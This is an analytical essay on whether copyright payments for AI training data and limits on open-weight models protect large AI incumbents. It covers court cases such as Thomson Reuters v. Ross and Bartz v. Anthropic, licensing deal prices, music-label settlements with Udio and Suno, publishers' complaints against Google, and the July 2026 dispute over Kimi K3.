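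*Submission of David Lowery* (Lowery, 2024) dismisses as a "red herring" the argument that paying for training data would harm competition. Lowery, a founding member of the band Camper Van Beethoven who also teaches at the University of Georgia, submitted the document, now on the US Justice Department's website, to a workshop on competition in AI that the Department ran with Stanford's business school. He quoted Microsoft's warning to the Copyright Office that a consent requirement would leave AI "to a small set of companies" able to run large licensing programmes. He wrote that hearing this from Microsoft, of all companies, "should tell us all we need to know".

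Large firms may well say they are defending start-ups because that sounds better than defending themselves. But if copyright payments reliably protected Microsoft, it should have welcomed them, as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts. Instead, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI all argued for training without payment. They apparently expected to lose more by paying than they would gain from having fewer rivals. This makes copyright unlike the usual story of regulatory capture, but it does not refute a16z, since payments can hurt incumbents and still hurt newcomers more.

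Lowery also compared music streaming with video streaming. In American music streaming, where the law gives services a compulsory licence for compositions, he put YouTube's share above 50% and Spotify's at 30%. In video streaming, where services have to negotiate, customers have many choices and competitors have caught up with Netflix. But Amazon was the competitor that had nearly overtaken Netflix, and others belong to Disney and Apple. The companies that entered that market had the money to buy or make a catalogue, as a16z would have predicted.

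He expects strong copyright to get works to the developer that can use them best. The bidder with the most money often wins an auction, but an owner doesn't need to hold one, because it can sell the same archive to every developer that asks. The biggest risk for entrants is that an owner signs an exclusive contract with another developer or refuses to sell to them.

The U.S. Copyright Office acknowledged in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, published on 9 May 2025, that licensing "will always be easier for those with deeper pockets", and more so as the number of works grows. The Office concluded that this did not change the fair use analysis and that antitrust law should deal with any wider harm to competition. In a footnote, it added that small developers have other costs, such as computing, which may be larger.

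The Office found that voluntary licensing can work where there are few owners or they sell in bulk, as in popular music and stock photography. It did not think the deals so far showed that licensing could cover every training need. It recommended leaving the market alone for now, and suggested that small developers might prefer paying a percentage of revenue to paying a large sum upfront.

Judges need not follow this advice. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) notes that the Trump administration had fired the Librarian of Congress the day before the advice was released and reportedly fired the head of the Copyright Office the day after. The U.S. Copyright Office describes the text as a pre-publication version on its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* page and expects no substantive changes in the final one.

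### What American courts have asked developers to pay for

In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, federal judge William Alsup in California held that training Claude on books was fair use. He also approved of Anthropic scanning printed books it had bought, but he did not excuse its downloading of more than 7 million pirated books to keep in a permanent library.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought unlicensed training would often be illegal if authors could show that machine-written text was crowding out their work. He rejected the warning that requiring payment would stop the technology, because companies expecting to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from it would find a way to pay. That reasoning is fair for Meta, but it doesn't address start-ups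 that expect to earn much less.

Both judges limited their rulings to the facts before them, as EconoTimes points out in *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. An appeals court ruled against fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* in September 2026, but it stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, Williams (2026) judged that the question was still open on 5 November.

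This uncertainty probably favours large developers more than any price does today. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. A court can choose a low figure for a small company, but the minimum still applies to each work, so 100,000 books would cost at least $75 million. An incumbent can insure against that risk, set money aside or settle. A start-up that used the same books would struggle to raise money until the law was clear.

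### Payment for piracy and payment for training

Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion before a trial on the pirated library. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that copyright owners have claimed about 91% of them. The judge gave final approval in July and awarded the authors' lawyers more than $101 million, according to The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Authors often share the rest with their publishers, so Carrier and Slater put a typical author's portion at $1,500.

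Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is a poor guide to what training data would cost a start-up, though people cite it as one. It resolved a claim about how Anthropic obtained the books. Judge Alsup had held that training on them needed no permission. Under his ruling, at least, a developer that buys its copies would not owe such a payment.

Carrier and Slater's own figures allow a rough estimate of what lawful copies cost. They write that Google spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million books, which comes to between $5 and $25 a book. At $10 each, scanning the 482,000 books in the settlement would cost about $5 million, or one three-hundredth of what Anthropic paid.

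Carrier and Slater argue that if courts forbid the use of pirated libraries, every newcomer will have to scan millions of books, and only the largest technology companies could match Google's effort. Matching Google's 40 million books would cost $400 million, but scanning the 7 million in Anthropic's pirated library would cost $70 million. That is about half the price of a $139 million training run, which would be a serious but not impossible burden for a newcomer. Scanning a collection the size of the settlement's would add less than 4% to the cost of the run.

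Anthropic did gain something by paying late. It used the books when it was small and settled when it could afford to. The settlement equalled about a fifth of its annualised revenue in October 2025 and about 2% of the $65 billion it was heading for in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but not the models. A newcomer that obeys the law from the start has to pay up front, although it pays far less per book.

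### What the disclosed deals cost

Most prices for copyright licences are secret, but a few are public. The Wall Street Journal reported the terms of the News Corp and New York Times deals below, and Reuters reported the terms for Reddit and the image library Freepik. One author published an offer from HarperCollins, half of which would have gone to him. The table compares these prices with two computing budgets: the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on computing for research and training in 2024, and the $139 million cost of a newcomer's single training run.

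| Works and buyer | Reported price | Share of $5 billion | Share of $139 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp articles, OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits | 1% a year | 36% a year |
| Reddit posts, Google | About $60 million a year | 1.2% | 43% |
| New York Times articles, Amazon | $20–25 million a year | 0.4–0.5% | 14–18% |
| 1,000 HarperCollins books for three years | $5 million, at $5,000 each | 0.1% | 3.6% |
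| 100 million Freepik images | $2–4 million, at 2–4 cents each | 0.04–0.08% | 1.4–2.9% |

A developer that bought the first three would pay up to $135 million a year. This is less than 3% of the large budget, but it would almost double the cost of the newcomer's training run. If the prices are the same for everyone, a16z is right about firms the newcomer's size.

Sellers may charge small developers less. A publisher can deliver another copy of its archive at almost no cost, so it gains by accepting $1 million from a start-up that can't pay $50 million. The disclosed deals also cover more than permission to train. Reddit supplies a continuing feed of new posts, and OpenAI can show News Corp's articles in its answers. The Copyright Office noted that doubts about fair use distort the market, because some developers pay to avoid a lawsuit and others refuse in the hope of winning one. Apart from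 Freepik's, which Reuters did not name, the buyers in the table are all among the largest in the industry. Either small developers rarely get such deals, or their deals go unreported.

The founder of Stability AI, then a start-up, said that the computing to train the first Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000. At the going rate of 3 cents each, 2 billion images would have cost $60 million, a hundred times the computing bill and more than half of the $101 million that Stability raised in 2022. Copyright payments at that rate would probably have kept the company from starting, or made it use far fewer images.

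Paying for training data is a small burden for a leading laboratory and only an indirect one for a company that rents a model. It could be decisive for developers in between, which train their own models on a limited budget and are the most likely to challenge the leaders.

### Britain and the European Union

British law lets people copy works for computational analysis without permission, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a wider exception that would cover commercial training on any work whose owner had not opted out. Musicians and writers campaigned against it. Parliament passed a data law in June 2025 that required a report on the issue but did not settle it. In March 2026 the government said it no longer favoured the opt-out plan, and the narrow exception remains in force.

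British start-ups need permission to train on copyrighted work where an American rival may not, but they can avoid this handicap by training abroad. Getty Images sued Stability, a London company, and dropped its complaint about training because it couldn't show that any had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court held that the finished model was not an infringing copy. Most start-ups can rent computers in another country, so the rule probably does more to move training out of Britain than to protect incumbents there.

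A 2019 EU directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has opted out, and research organisations may ignore opt-outs. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and the US Copyright Office reads this duty as covering any company that offers its model in Europe, wherever it trained it. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI, holding that the exception did not cover its models' memorisation of song lyrics. In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for payment to creators, which did not change the law.

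Opt-outs put late arrivals at a disadvantage, although a start-up pays nothing for works whose owners stay silent. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined a widely used collection of web text and found that in about a year websites had closed off roughly 5% of the collection and more than a quarter of its most important sources. Developers that had already copied those pages kept them. An American start-up faces the same problem however the courts rule on fair use, because a website can block its software without suing.

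### Remedies that change what entrants pay

Under a collective licence, one organisation sells permission on behalf of many owners, as ASCAP does for American songwriters. A developer then signs one contract instead of thousands, which removes much of the legal work that Engine complained about. Courts have accepted these schemes under antitrust law as long as buyers can still deal with owners directly. The Copyright Office asked the Justice Department for guidance on AI. If voluntary schemes left gaps, the Office would prefer extended collective licensing, which covers every owner in a field except those who withdraw.

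A single contract may still cost more than a newcomer can pay. Like compliance costs, a flat fee is hardest on small firms, and charging a percentage of revenue avoids this. If a collecting society asked for 2% of revenue, a start-up with $5 million would pay $100,000 and a company with $65 billion would pay $1.3 billion. Newton-Rex told the Copyright Office that small companies were already sharing revenue with copyright owners in this way, without paying in advance.

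American internet radio has had both per-song royalties and royalties set as a percentage of revenue. In 2002 stations faced a royalty of 0.07 cents per song for each listener, and many small ones said it exceeded their income. Congress passed a law that year letting them negotiate to pay a percentage of revenue instead. When such terms lapsed at the end of 2015, Live365, which hosted thousands of small stations, closed within weeks. It had also lost its investors, so the royalty was not the only cause.

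A statutory licence would stop owners from refusing newcomers or selling exclusively to incumbents, two problems that discounts can't fix. The Copyright Office opposed such a licence for AI because a rate written into law takes years to negotiate and is hard to change. Lowery would object that the rate is usually too low. a16z's complaint about unmatched royalties would also remain, because someone would still have to find the author of each blog post. A collecting society could put the unclaimed money into a general fund, but then the payment would work more like a tax than a royalty.

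Legislators could also copy SB 53 and exempt developers below a revenue threshold. Unlike an exemption from safety law, an exemption from copyright payments could be challenged under an international agreement on intellectual property. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel found that a 1998 US law broke that agreement by excusing many bars, restaurants and shops from paying to play broadcast music. A large company could also avoid paying by letting an exempt start-up do the training and then buying the start-up, unless the law made the payment due on the sale.

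Developers can avoid payment by using open datasets. In June 2025 researchers led by the non-profit EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or free to reuse. Two small models they trained on it performed about as well as models of the same size from Meta's first two Llama generations, the second released in July 2023. That put a developer relying on free text roughly two years behind. Results for images look more promising. In 2023 another group trained an image generator on about 70 million freely licensed pictures, and people rated its output about as highly as that of Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on a far larger collection.

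Governments could pay to enlarge such collections, as ASCAP suggested when it mentioned grants and public funding. Courts can help too. In 2024 a Hamburg court held that Germany's research exception covered LAION, the non-profit that compiled the image dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, when it copied a photographer's picture. But LAION publishes links rather than pictures, so a start-up that uses its list still has to download each image and needs its own legal ground for doing so.

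## Copyright owners that compete with AI developers

Discounts and revenue shares help a start-up that can't afford training data, but they don't help when the data's owner sells a competing product, because that owner may prefer not to sell the data. It can refuse a copyright licence, sue a developer that uses the works anyway, or offer a licence whose terms protect its own business. Carrier and Slater link such refusals to the "innovator's dilemma", in which leading firms tend to improve their existing products and miss the inventions that replace them.

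### What Ross copied from Westlaw

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence after entering an IBM competition. A lawyer could type a question in plain English, and Ross's search engine answered with passages from about ten million court opinions, which are not under copyright. The engine generated no text. Ross's main competitor was Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Ross asked for a licence to Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, according to the ABA Journal.

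Westlaw's editors add "headnotes" to each opinion. These are short statements of the points of law it decides, each linked to the matching passage. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the appeals court's opinion, describes how the headnotes ended up in Ross's training data. Ross hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant, so that the software could learn what a good answer looks like. The drafters based many of the questions on headnotes because that was quick. The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

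Ross pointed out that it had used only about 25,000 of 28 million headnotes, or less than 0.1%, as Law360 reported. None of them appeared in its search results.

The refusal did not keep Ross out of the market. Ross advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. According to the Law Gazette, it raised $13.1 million over seven rounds. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, and that December ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020) told customers that the platform would close at the end of January 2021. News reports usually blame the cost of the litigation, but the founders wrote that insurance covered it and that the company closed because the lawsuit had stopped it from raising another round of funding. They accused Westlaw of "using litigation as a weapon". Ross might have struggled to raise money in 2020 anyway. It closed before any court had ruled on its fair use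 defence, and the first ruling against it came four years later.

### The fair use rulings

In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the copyright dispute between Thomson Reuters and Ross to a jury. He changed his mind in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (Bibas, 2025) and held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. American courts weigh four factors when deciding fair use: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. According to LawSites (2025), Ross won on two of them but lost on the copying's purpose and market effect, which the judge thought mattered most. Press Gazette quotes his finding that Ross "meant to compete with Westlaw by developing a market substitute".

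Bibas also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. This is awkward because it lets Thomson Reuters complain of losing licence sales that it had refused to make. If other courts follow him, refusing to license to a rival will not weaken an owner's position in a fair use case.

His better argument was that Ross could have created the same material itself. If a lawyer paid $50 an hour took 15 minutes to write each question from an opinion, 25,000 questions would have cost about $310,000, or 2% of the money Ross raised. At an hour each, they would have cost $1.25 million, a little under 10%. Either way, Ross could probably have managed without a licence from Westlaw, and the lawsuit did far more damage than Westlaw's refusal to grant one.

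The appeals court affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026, becoming the first in the United States to decide a fair use case about AI training. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search function on its headnotes, so both companies had used them for much the same thing.

*Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025) supports Ross and came from newer companies in the same business, which would have to follow the rule. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) also sides with Ross, objecting that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. The objection has some force, because Westlaw's guidelines tell editors to generally follow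 the court's own language. But Bibas had already set aside the headnotes that stayed close to the opinions, so the 2,243 were Thomson Reuters's strongest examples.

Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December, and Ross plans to petition the Supreme Court (Faisal 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). The Supreme Court takes few of the cases it is asked to hear, and if it declines this one, a trial court still has to decide other questions, including whether some of the copyrights have expired.

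The ruling may not apply far beyond direct rivals. In April, the same court had let UpCodes keep using copyrighted technical standards during a lawsuit because it found that use transformative, according to Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*.

### What became of Ross's competition claims

Ross countersued under antitrust law, alleging that Thomson Reuters controlled most of the legal research market. As National Magazine explains, Ross also alleged that databases of public law, search tools and complete research platforms were three separate markets. Westlaw sold its database only with its search tools. Ross called this tying, which means selling one product on condition that the buyer takes another. A company with a better search tool but no database could not sell to Westlaw's customers.

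Ross also claimed that the copyright suit was a sham. To prove that, it had to show that no reasonable litigant could have expected to win and that Thomson Reuters sued to harm competition. LawSites (2022) reports that Judge Leonard Stark dismissed this claim because Ross gave no specific facts, but let the tying claim continue. Thomson Reuters has since won twice on copyright, so a sham claim would now be hopeless even if the company had sued to harm competition.

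Ross's tying claim failed in September 2024. Bibas (2024), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that a database and its search tools are separate products only if enough customers want to buy them separately. Ross offered an email from one large law firm, Skadden, and testimony from its own staff, who could name only the US Justice Department as an interested buyer. Ross also argued that West used to sell court opinions in printed books without a search tool. Bibas answered that the books had indexes, and that few customers now want case law without a way to search it.

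Bibas's other reason was that Ross's expert had defined the relevant markets in nine short paragraphs, with no economic modelling and little analysis of competitors. He therefore didn't decide whether Thomson Reuters had the power to exclude rivals, so the decision doesn't clear the company of being a monopolist. It does show how expensive proving the charge is for a start-up that had already been closed for more than three years.

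### The record companies' deals with Udio and Suno

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued the start-ups Udio and Suno in June 2024, alleging that they had copied recordings to train software that turns a written description into a finished song. Suno replied that the labels saw it as a threat to their market share. The labels had a real legal grievance over the copying, but the songs also compete with theirs for listeners.

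Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner followed in November. Universal and Udio announced a licensed service for 2026 in which subscribers would make, play and share songs inside a "walled garden". Udio immediately stopped downloads. Customers who had paid to use their songs elsewhere were angry, and Udio gave them 48 hours to download the songs they had already made.

Warner's settlement with Suno later that month was looser. Suno agreed to replace its models with licensed ones, to let only paying customers download songs and to cap how many they could download each month. Artists could decide whether Suno's users might imitate their voices. Universal and Sony continued to sue Suno. The prices are secret, but the terms seem to reflect bargaining strength. Suno had just raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion, so it could afford to hold out longer than Udio.

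The labels gained money and a new source of royalties. Universal also gained a restriction that a court might not have ordered. Songs made on Udio can't leave it, so they can't compete with Universal's on Spotify, even if they copy nothing that Universal owns. Fraud is a respectable reason for the restriction. The streaming service Deezer said in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully machine-made tracks a day, and that up to 70% of the plays of those tracks were fraudulent. A download cap limits that kind of fraud, but it also limits honest musicians who use the tools.

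Independent artists had less reason to be pleased. Irving Azoff, a manager who founded the Music Artists Coalition, warned that artists tend to get scraps from partnerships like Universal's. Universal said it would share the proceeds. Tony Justice, a country musician, had already brought class actions against both start-ups on behalf of independents whom the big labels' lawsuits did not represent. In January 2026 Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, made its own agreement with Udio. The agreement helps Merlin's members, but not songwriters without a label. Lowery, who favours strong copyright, similarly complains that the big labels can afford to police online piracy of their works and independents can't.

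Competition critics worry about the next music generator, which will need agreements with the same three companies. Those companies sell about two thirds of the world's recorded music and can ask for the same restrictions. The labels can answer that they have not favored a single developer. Warner licensed both Udio and Suno, and in November 2025 all three labels signed with another start-up, Klay. So far the deals have let new companies enter the market while giving the labels a say over what those companies may sell.

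### The publishers' case against Google

Publishers say the AI developers, above all Google, are the incumbents. Lowery, following the law professor Jonathan Barnett, argues that without strong copyright, a large firm can copy a small firm's work and distribute it on a scale the small firm can't match. He calls copyright "a natural brake on monopoly". It can have that effect only if copyright owners can afford to refuse permission to use their work, and publishers say they can't afford to refuse Google.

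Since 2024 Google has put AI Overviews, machine-written summaries, above many of its search results. A publisher can tell Google not to use its pages to train Gemini models, but that setting doesn't cover search. To stay out of the summaries, a publisher has to block all previews of its pages, which makes its ordinary links less attractive, or leave Google's search results altogether. A Google executive testified in May 2025 that the company's search division could train its AI on pages whose owners had opted out of other AI training.

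Publishers fear that people who read Google's AI summaries won't click through to their sites. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches that produced an AI summary and in 15% of those that didn't. The difference may overstate the effect of the summaries, because Google tends to show them for questions that a short answer can settle. Google disputes the figures and says that the total traffic it sends to websites has been fairly stable.

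Chegg, which sells help with homework, sued Google in the United States in February 2025. Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, followed in September. Both say that Google makes publishers supply material for its AI answers in return for traffic they can't get anywhere else. In the US government's case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that the company was a monopolist in general search. The government asked him to make Google offer publishers a separate opt-out for AI, and in September 2025 he declined.

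This theory is close to the one Ross lost on, but the publishers have better evidence. OpenAI and Amazon pay to use news articles in deals that don't include search indexing, so there is plainly separate demand for use of the articles and for indexing. A court has already defined the search market and found that Google dominates it. The publishers still have to show that Google's condition harms competition and not just their income.

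European regulators have gone further than the American court. The Independent Publishers Alliance complained to the European Commission in mid-2025, and on 9 December the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google uses publishers' pages for AI answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. The European Publishers Council filed its own complaint in February 2026. Opening an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the Commission has no legal deadline for finishing one.

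The Commission is also looking at YouTube, where Google can train on users' videos but YouTube's terms forbid rival developers to do so. In that part of the case, Google is in Westlaw's position because it holds material that competitors want and keeps it for its own models.

Britain chose to regulate Google rather than prosecute it. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the authority set conditions on the company's conduct. In January 2026 the regulator proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews while still appearing in search. This would be a modest remedy, since it leaves publishers and Google to bargain over the price. A publisher might also hesitate to opt out if its competitors stay in the summaries and take the remaining clicks.

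Carrier and Slater think the publishers' copyright argument goes too far. Newspapers constantly report facts that other newspapers discovered, and a right to stop Google from summarising facts would let whoever published a fact first block everyone else. That is a good reason not to extend copyright, but the competition complaint could still be valid, because a monopolist can break competition law by attaching an unfair condition to something that copyright law allows. Carrier and Slater themselves suggest that some conduct involving copyright may be illegal tying.

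### When competition law limits a copyright owner

A company acting alone may usually choose its customers, and a copyright owner has a stronger claim to do so than most. If courts forced owners to share their works, the courts would have to set the price, and people would have less reason to create works that rivals could demand to use. An American appeals court held in *Data General v. Grumman* (1994) that an owner's wish to keep others from using its work is presumptively a valid business reason for refusing. A rival that is refused usually has to make its own version.

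European law allows more exceptions. In the *Magill* case, British and Irish broadcasters each published a guide to their own programmes and refused to license the listings to a magazine that wanted to print them together. The EU's highest court ruled against the broadcasters in 1995 because the magazine could not exist without the listings, viewers wanted it, and the broadcasters had no justification beyond keeping the market for themselves. Ross would probably have failed this test as well, because it could have written its own questions.

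Antitrust law is stricter with copyright owners that act together. If the three major record labels agreed not to license a particular start-up, each would risk antitrust liability, although each could lawfully refuse on its own. Suing together is safer, because the test for sham litigation protects any lawsuit with a reasonable chance of success.

An exclusive licence can also break competition law if it closes off too much of a market. American courts rarely object when a deal ties up less than about 30 or 40% of the supply. Universal has roughly 30% of recorded music, so an exclusive licence from Universal would be near that threshold, and exclusive licences from two of the big labels would be well above it. Most known deals for training data are not exclusive. Reddit, for example, sold access to both Google and OpenAI.

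A developer sued by a copyright owner can raise the defence of copyright misuse. A court that finds misuse will refuse to enforce the copyright until the misuse ends. In the leading case, *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company's licence barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. The defendants had copied the program and had never signed that licence, but they still won. Suno could similarly cite the terms that Universal imposed on Udio, if those terms restrict songs that contain nothing of Universal's. But a limit on downloads is much milder than a 99-year ban on competing, so the argument would be hard to win.

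Ross raised this defence too, and LawSites reports that Bibas rejected it. Napster, the file-sharing service, got a little further in 2002, when a judge allowed it to investigate whether the record companies had misused their copyrights through a joint venture whose contract restricted Napster's dealings with individual labels. Napster was bankrupt within months, and no court decided the question. A defence that takes years to prove may be of little use to a start-up.

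### Who the incumbent is

Thomson Reuters is the incumbent in legal research. Its average daily revenue in 2024 was more than Ross ever raised. It owned the copyrighted works and sold the rival product, so this is the clearest case of copyright helping an established firm against a newcomer. Competition continued after Ross closed. Ross's founders sent customers to three other services, including Casetext, which built a successful AI assistant for lawyers. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext for $650 million in 2023.

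In music, who counts as the incumbent depends on the market. The labels are incumbents in recorded music, where Suno is a newcomer. But Suno leads in AI-generated songs, and it trained its models before it had any licence. A new start-up has to obtain licences or risk the same lawsuits, so the settlements may eventually protect Suno as well as the labels.

Google is the incumbent in search and is much larger than Penske Media, which owns famous magazines. If a court or regulator gives publishers a real right to refuse the use of their material, Google will be the immediate loser. AI start-ups could gain or lose, because Google would no longer get its material free, but large publishers would have more power to charge start-ups too.

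## Restrictions on open-weight models and distillation

A start-up that cannot afford the data or computing to train a large model can download one that someone else has trained. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the argument about incumbents is now also about trade and national security. Officials in Washington have considered limits on the models and have accused Chinese developers of keeping up by distillation. Limits on the models or on distillation could reduce a real danger, but they would also help the companies that sell access to closed models.

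### How an open model holds prices down

Open weights are free to download, but running them takes chips and electricity, and Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that this cost rises with use. Still, anyone with enough hardware can offer the same model, so competition between hosting companies should push its price towards the cost of computing. The developer that published the weights can't raise the price afterwards.

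That price limits what the sellers of closed models can charge. Suppose a business can run an open model for 94 cents a task and thinks a closed model's answers are worth 30 cents more. It will pay up to $1.24 for the closed model. If the government bans the open model, the business might fall back on an older one that costs 74 cents a task but gives answers worth 40 cents less than the open model's. It will then pay up to $1.44 for the closed model. The seller can charge 20 cents more without improving its model, whatever the government's reason for the ban.

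In July 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of 94 cents per task for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.80, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. In early assessments, K3 performed as well as Opus 4.8 but worse than Sol. A company switching from Opus to K3 would have saved almost half, while one switching from Sol would have saved about 10% and got a weaker model.

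These figures suggest that K3 put pressure mainly on Opus, which was already under pressure from Sol. A business that liked Sol as much as Opus had no reason to pay Anthropic much more than $1.04, whether or not K3 existed. Removing an open model protects closed sellers' prices most when there are few of them or they don't compete hard.

Some early reviewers also thought K3 was a weaker substitute than its benchmark results implied. Semafor reported after a week that K3 used far more tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) than its American counterparts. TheZvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was too expensive to take over the work of smaller open models. But open models may keep getting cheaper to run. In late November another Chinese company, Z.AI, released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

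Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, sees a drawback in open-weight models, which he calls "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better models. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that closed laboratories would have less profit to reinvest and would find it harder to raise money, but he welcomes this because AI would spread more widely and people would have more time to solve its problems.

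Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, is less convinced that investment would suffer. He argues that customers who want the best model will keep paying for it, and that if they switch, the extra quality was not worth the price. Linux copied many functions of Windows, and companies built large businesses on top of it. The comparison is imperfect, since writing a new version of Linux did not require $139 million of computing. On either view, open models reduce the profits of the established laboratories, which is why any limit on open models invites suspicion.

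### Kimi K3 and the arguments of July 2026

Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, released K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights on the 27th. A week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". K3 then beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 in a blind test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Lambert thought a lead of six to nine months over open or Chinese models had shrunk to three to five.

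Sacks reacted the next day by blaming American rules. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, he wrote that the country was "tying itself in knots" and warned of "companies seeking regulatory capture". He did not ask for limits on Chinese models.

Ball's post appeared in the same few days and made a forecast as well as the argument about investment. As The Decoder paraphrases it, Ball dismissed banning open source as "one of the dumber motifs of AI policy discussion" because officials would not need a ban. They could use informal guidance, such as a Federal Reserve warning about possible backdoors (hidden ways in) in Chinese models, to create enough doubt that regulated companies such as banks would stay away. The reasons given would not have to be good. Ball expected the administration to try some version of this.

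The post's wording fits a forecast better than a request, and Lambert describes Ball as personally supportive of open models. But critics could still read it as advice to the government, because Ball, an OpenAI executive, had publicly explained how the state could shield his employer from competition without proving anything. Stout called the method protectionism without the usual burden of proof.

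Other reports suggested that AI companies had asked for more. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) relays a claim, made to Axios by an anonymous source close to the administration, that leading laboratories or their allies press for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. In Uren's account, the source named no laboratory. Axios also reported, in a passage that Lambert quotes, that officials had considered several limits in 2025, evidently before K3 existed. One was an advisory discouraging American companies from using Chinese models. Another would have made American hosts of those models liable for security breaches.

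On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable 5 on an industrial scale, using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP" and raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026).

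Two days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared an open letter against restricting open-weight models. Just Security counted 179 companies behind it, with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joining later. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training it or paying frontier prices, and let customers avoid depending on a single supplier. It asks policymakers not to impose "premature restrictions".

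Google and OpenAI make most of their AI money from closed models, so their signatures are evidence against the simple claim that closed developers want open models banned. But they gave up little by signing, since the letter never mentions China or K3 and accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern.

The other signatories had interests too. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) notes that Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs an open model, and that the coding company Replit builds its service on other firms' models and would like them to be cheaper. She suggests that OpenAI may have feared government deciding which models companies can offer.

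Anthropic did not sign. Sacks and others accused it of using safety to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights, Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He conceded that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

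Amodei asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Just Security described his position as an "indirect way" of eliminating Anthropic's main open-source competitors. This overstates what he wrote, since he wanted to deter distillation and said a blanket ban was the wrong remedy. His main worry was that an authoritarian government might gain permanent military superiority, and he noted that a model trained in secret could be more dangerous than a published one.

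The measures would still have the effect that Just Security describes, whatever his motive. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, so American customers would wait at least twice as long for K3's successor. A chip rule that doesn't mention open weights could therefore do more to support the prices of closed models than a narrow rule about who may use open-weight models.

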